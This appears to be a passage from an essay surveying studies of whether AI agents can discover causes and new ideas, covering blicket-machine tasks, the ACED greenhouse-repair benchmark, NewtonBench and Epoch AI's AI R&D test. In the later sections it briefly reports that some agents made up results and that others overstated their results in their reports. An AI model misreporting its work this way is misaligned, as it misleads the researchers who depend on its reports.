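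According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2022 study found that reinforcement-learning agents learned the causal structures in their training but couldn't handle new ones. The language models GPT-3 and PaLM couldn't work out the causal structure from observations. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues found that language-model agents could identify the rule when any one blicket was enough to start the machine, but failed when the machine needed a combination. Adults have a similar bias toward the first kind of rule.

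*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) let adults and six language models test any combination of four objects on a machine for as long as they liked. In one version, either of two objects could start the machine, and in the other, both had to be on it together. A correct solution identified both the objects and the rule.

| | Either object is enough | Both objects needed |
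|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers, but those were six people per rule, chosen because they had solved the task perfectly. GPT-5 did better than the average participant and needed about as many tests. In successful attempts at the harder version, GPT-5 averaged 10 tests and people averaged 11.

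Neither was very efficient. If the machine needs both objects 2 and 4, someone could start it by putting all four objects on it, then leave out each one in turn. The machine would stop only when 2 or 4 was missing, so five tests are enough. People had a good reason to run more tests, since they didn't learn which two rules were possible until they had finished testing.

In the harder version of the experiment, participants did best when they ran their own tests and saw the results. Of those who did, 69% identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests and 12% of those who proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's.

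A good test must also be able to prove the tester wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the blicket task to measure how often language models choose such tests. The models alternate between guessing and testing, and the paper compares how many tests fit the current guess with how many go against it.

### Repairing a simulated greenhouse

A blicket machine with four objects and two possible rules has only 32 possible explanations. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much harder test. A production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to produce less, and the agent has to find out why and recommend a repair.

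The system has about 25 controls and 26 measurements. Up to 15 times, the agent can either measure 400 units as they are or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also write code to analyse the results. The scenarios sound realistic, but a program assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so an agent can't find the cause by recalling facts about greenhouses.

In one greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day when it should run about 26 times. This leaves the plants short of nutrients, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because all three depend on the planting date, which the agent can't see.

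Chen and colleagues score a repair by how much of the best possible improvement it achieves:

score = (result with the repair − result without it) ÷ (best possible result − result without it)

A repair passes if it scores at least 0.9. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre a week. If 1,040 is the best possible yield, a repair that reaches 1,000 achieves 310 of the possible 350 grams of improvement, so it scores 0.89 and just fails. Full success also requires an explanation that identifies the misleading correlations, a measurement that tracks the hidden cause, and the direction in which each effective control works.

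GPT-6 Astra fully succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. These are averages over three runs on 54 systems, and single runs varied a lot, with Sol's ranging from 22% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%.

The researchers could trace how far each attempt got because they could simulate every intervention an agent tried. The figures below come from each model's first run.

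| Share of attempts in which the agent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Tested it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Tried a repair that works | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a repair that works | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

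The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered and moved it in the right direction. Most of their attempts failed at the next step, usually because they used the wrong dose or needed a second control. Opus often failed earlier, either because it didn't test an effective control in isolation or because it moved the control only in the wrong direction. When agents tried a repair that worked, they recommended it 95% of the time.

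The kind of fault made a large difference. The next table shows how often each model recommended a working repair, with or without a correct explanation. The figures for Opus come from a single run on a larger set of 540 systems.

| What the repair required | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the one setting that affects a hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Moving a control against the direction the correlation suggests | 56% | 39% | 38% |
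| Finding a dose that is neither too low nor too high | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Combining two controls that work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Fixing two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Treating subgroups differently and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Two independent causes are hard to find because fixing either one brings only part of the possible improvement. An agent fails the test if it stops after the first repair that helps, and it may discard one of the two repairs it needs if it rejects any that helps less than expected.

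Agents did much better when they didn't have to decide what to investigate. In the second part of ACED, the agent collects data to answer a question about a specified effect or decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a system, got up to 90% of these tasks right, and Opus up to 94%. Using causal evidence is evidently a different skill from knowing which evidence to collect, and Fletcher's causal speculation has more to do with knowing what to collect.

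The researchers didn't test people on any of the repairs, so the scores don't show whether people would do better. An engineer given 15 experiments and 25 controls of unknown function might also miss the second of two causes.

### A script that did almost as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple procedure that uses no language model. It measures the system once and ranks the controls by how strongly each correlates with output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two.

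This script repaired about 51% of the 54 systems, while GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, repaired 53%. Setting the controls at random repaired 13%. On the larger set, the script repaired 52.8% of the systems and Opus repaired 36.5%.

These figures count repairs but not explanations, and the script was poor at explaining causes. The script also had two advantages over the agents. It kept all its data, while the agents could see only their latest result and their own notes unless they used code to look up earlier data. It could also request controls by catalogue number. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, its repair rate rose from 50% to 65%, well above the script's.

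The script's success still suggests that correlation can aid causal reasoning, even though it is a poor way to judge causes. The script's correlations came from systems designed to make them misleading, but they were good enough to suggest what to test, and the experiments then eliminated the bad suggestions. In the toothpaste shop, the same procedure would rank toothpaste highly, give some away, find that brush sales hadn't changed and move on to another possible cause.

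This result somewhat weakens Premise 4 as a contrast between brains and computers, because a short program with no information about greenhouses can find a cause by acting. But most of the language models, despite their knowledge and reasoning, did worse than a simple method that used a ranked list and a few trials.

The script never repaired a system with two independent causes, or one whose subgroups needed different treatment, because it looks for single controls that help on average. Solving those cases requires a guess about how the parts of the system fit together. Both the script and the agents also chose from a catalogue that contained every control they needed, whereas the Wright brothers had to come up with the idea of twisting the wings themselves.

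### Finding altered laws of nature

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether agents can think up a hypothesis, since it requires them to write down a law. Its 108 false laws are altered versions of 12 real laws of physics, so agents can't succeed by remembering a textbook. Each false law appears in three settings of increasing difficulty, which makes 324 tasks.

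Suppose gravity follows

F = k m₁m₂ / rⁿ

with an unknown n. An agent can keep both masses fixed and double the distance. If the force falls to a quarter, n is 2, as in Newton's law. If it falls to an eighth, n is 3, because 2³ = 8. The harder settings hide the force, so the agent has to work it out from something else, such as the motion of an orbiting body.

GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 75.9% of all tasks, with 90.3% on the easiest and 40.3% on the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 65.4% overall, but only 16.7% on the hardest. The orbit network in the previous section, which had only observations of planets, ended up with a different false law in every sample. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents knew a lot of physics and could see which quantities went into the law. But they could also change one quantity at a time, which isn't possible with recorded observations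 of planets.

Adding even the lowest of four levels of random noise to the measurements reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. Real laboratories are far noisier, so success in noise-free simulations may not carry over to them.

Zheng and colleagues also found that running code helped weak models but hurt most of the strong ones. GPT-4.1 improved from 5.8% to 18.9%, while GPT-5 mini fell from 53.1% to 48.1%. The stronger models used code mostly to fit formulas, and the researchers suspect that this made them settle too early for a formula that was good enough. With code, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer phrases like "what if" relative to phrases like "verify". The children with the blicket machine, by contrast, kept exploring after their first success.

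More recent work shows that agents often handle their own evidence badly. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, on NewtonBench and a chemistry test. In about a quarter of the failures, the model recognised that its results conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. In others, it misread or made up results, or considered too few possibilities. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) cites an analysis of agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields, which found that they ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

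Yu and colleagues got better results by giving the model a running record of its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the questions still open. The model also had to compare several new hypotheses before choosing one, and check its final answer against the record. Its accuracy on NewtonBench rose from 46.6% to 60.9%, and the share of all attempts in which it kept a refuted belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. GPT-6 Astra also improved when it could see its full history. Together, these results suggest that some failures that look like an inability to reason about causes are due to poor record-keeping.

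### Whether AI can produce anything new

A common objection is that even a good experimenter of this kind only rearranges what people already know. Felin and Holweg call AI's use of data backward-looking, and Fletcher says that a system that depends on past data has no evidence about new actions. If they are right, AI should be unable to make an original discovery.

AI has already made new discoveries in mathematics. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science, with a machine-checked proof. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. In these logic puzzles, the solver has to satisfy a long list of conditions, each offering three ways to meet it. Anthropic published its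 own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a faster method. An internal Claude model found the core of that method with no human input, and it can't have copied the method from its training data, because nobody knew that such a method existed.

This is strong evidence that AI can produce something new, but it has little bearing on whether AI can find causes. A proof follows from axioms and definitions available from the start, so a computer can find and check it without measuring anything. To find out whether free toothpaste increases toothbrush sales, the computer would also need an assumption or a giveaway, and the result of a giveaway can mislead by chance.

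AI research is a better test of both abilities, because researchers have to invent a new training method and then try it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, which the agents had never seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their results in their reports.

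One method is a small sample, and it set a high standard because Epoch AI chose an idea that had worked well enough to publish. Most human ideas for training methods don't work that well. Still, the agents had the time, tools and freedom to experiment, and they didn't find anything comparable.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents investigated unpublished research questions. The agents did all the necessary engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The article argues that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Proving a theorem is an extreme case, because a proof checker can easily reject any number of bad attempts.

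Agents find new things in research when there is a clear score to improve. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an agent that searches for formulas predicting how AI models improve with size and data. On every task in the study, its formulas predicted results outside the original range more accurately than formulas people had derived. But a formula can extrapolate well without identifying a cause. Kepler's ellipses, for example, predict where the planets will be without explaining what causes them to move that way.

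A post on the forum LessWrong, *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, compares such improvements with deeper ones. In January 2026, an AI system made a piece of code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries, "but executed better". The post contrasts this with Muon, a training method from original human research in 2024, which cut the time to train a small language model by about 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The two percentages aren't comparable. The contrast is that the AI system improved an existing approach, whereas Muon's inventors introduced a new one.
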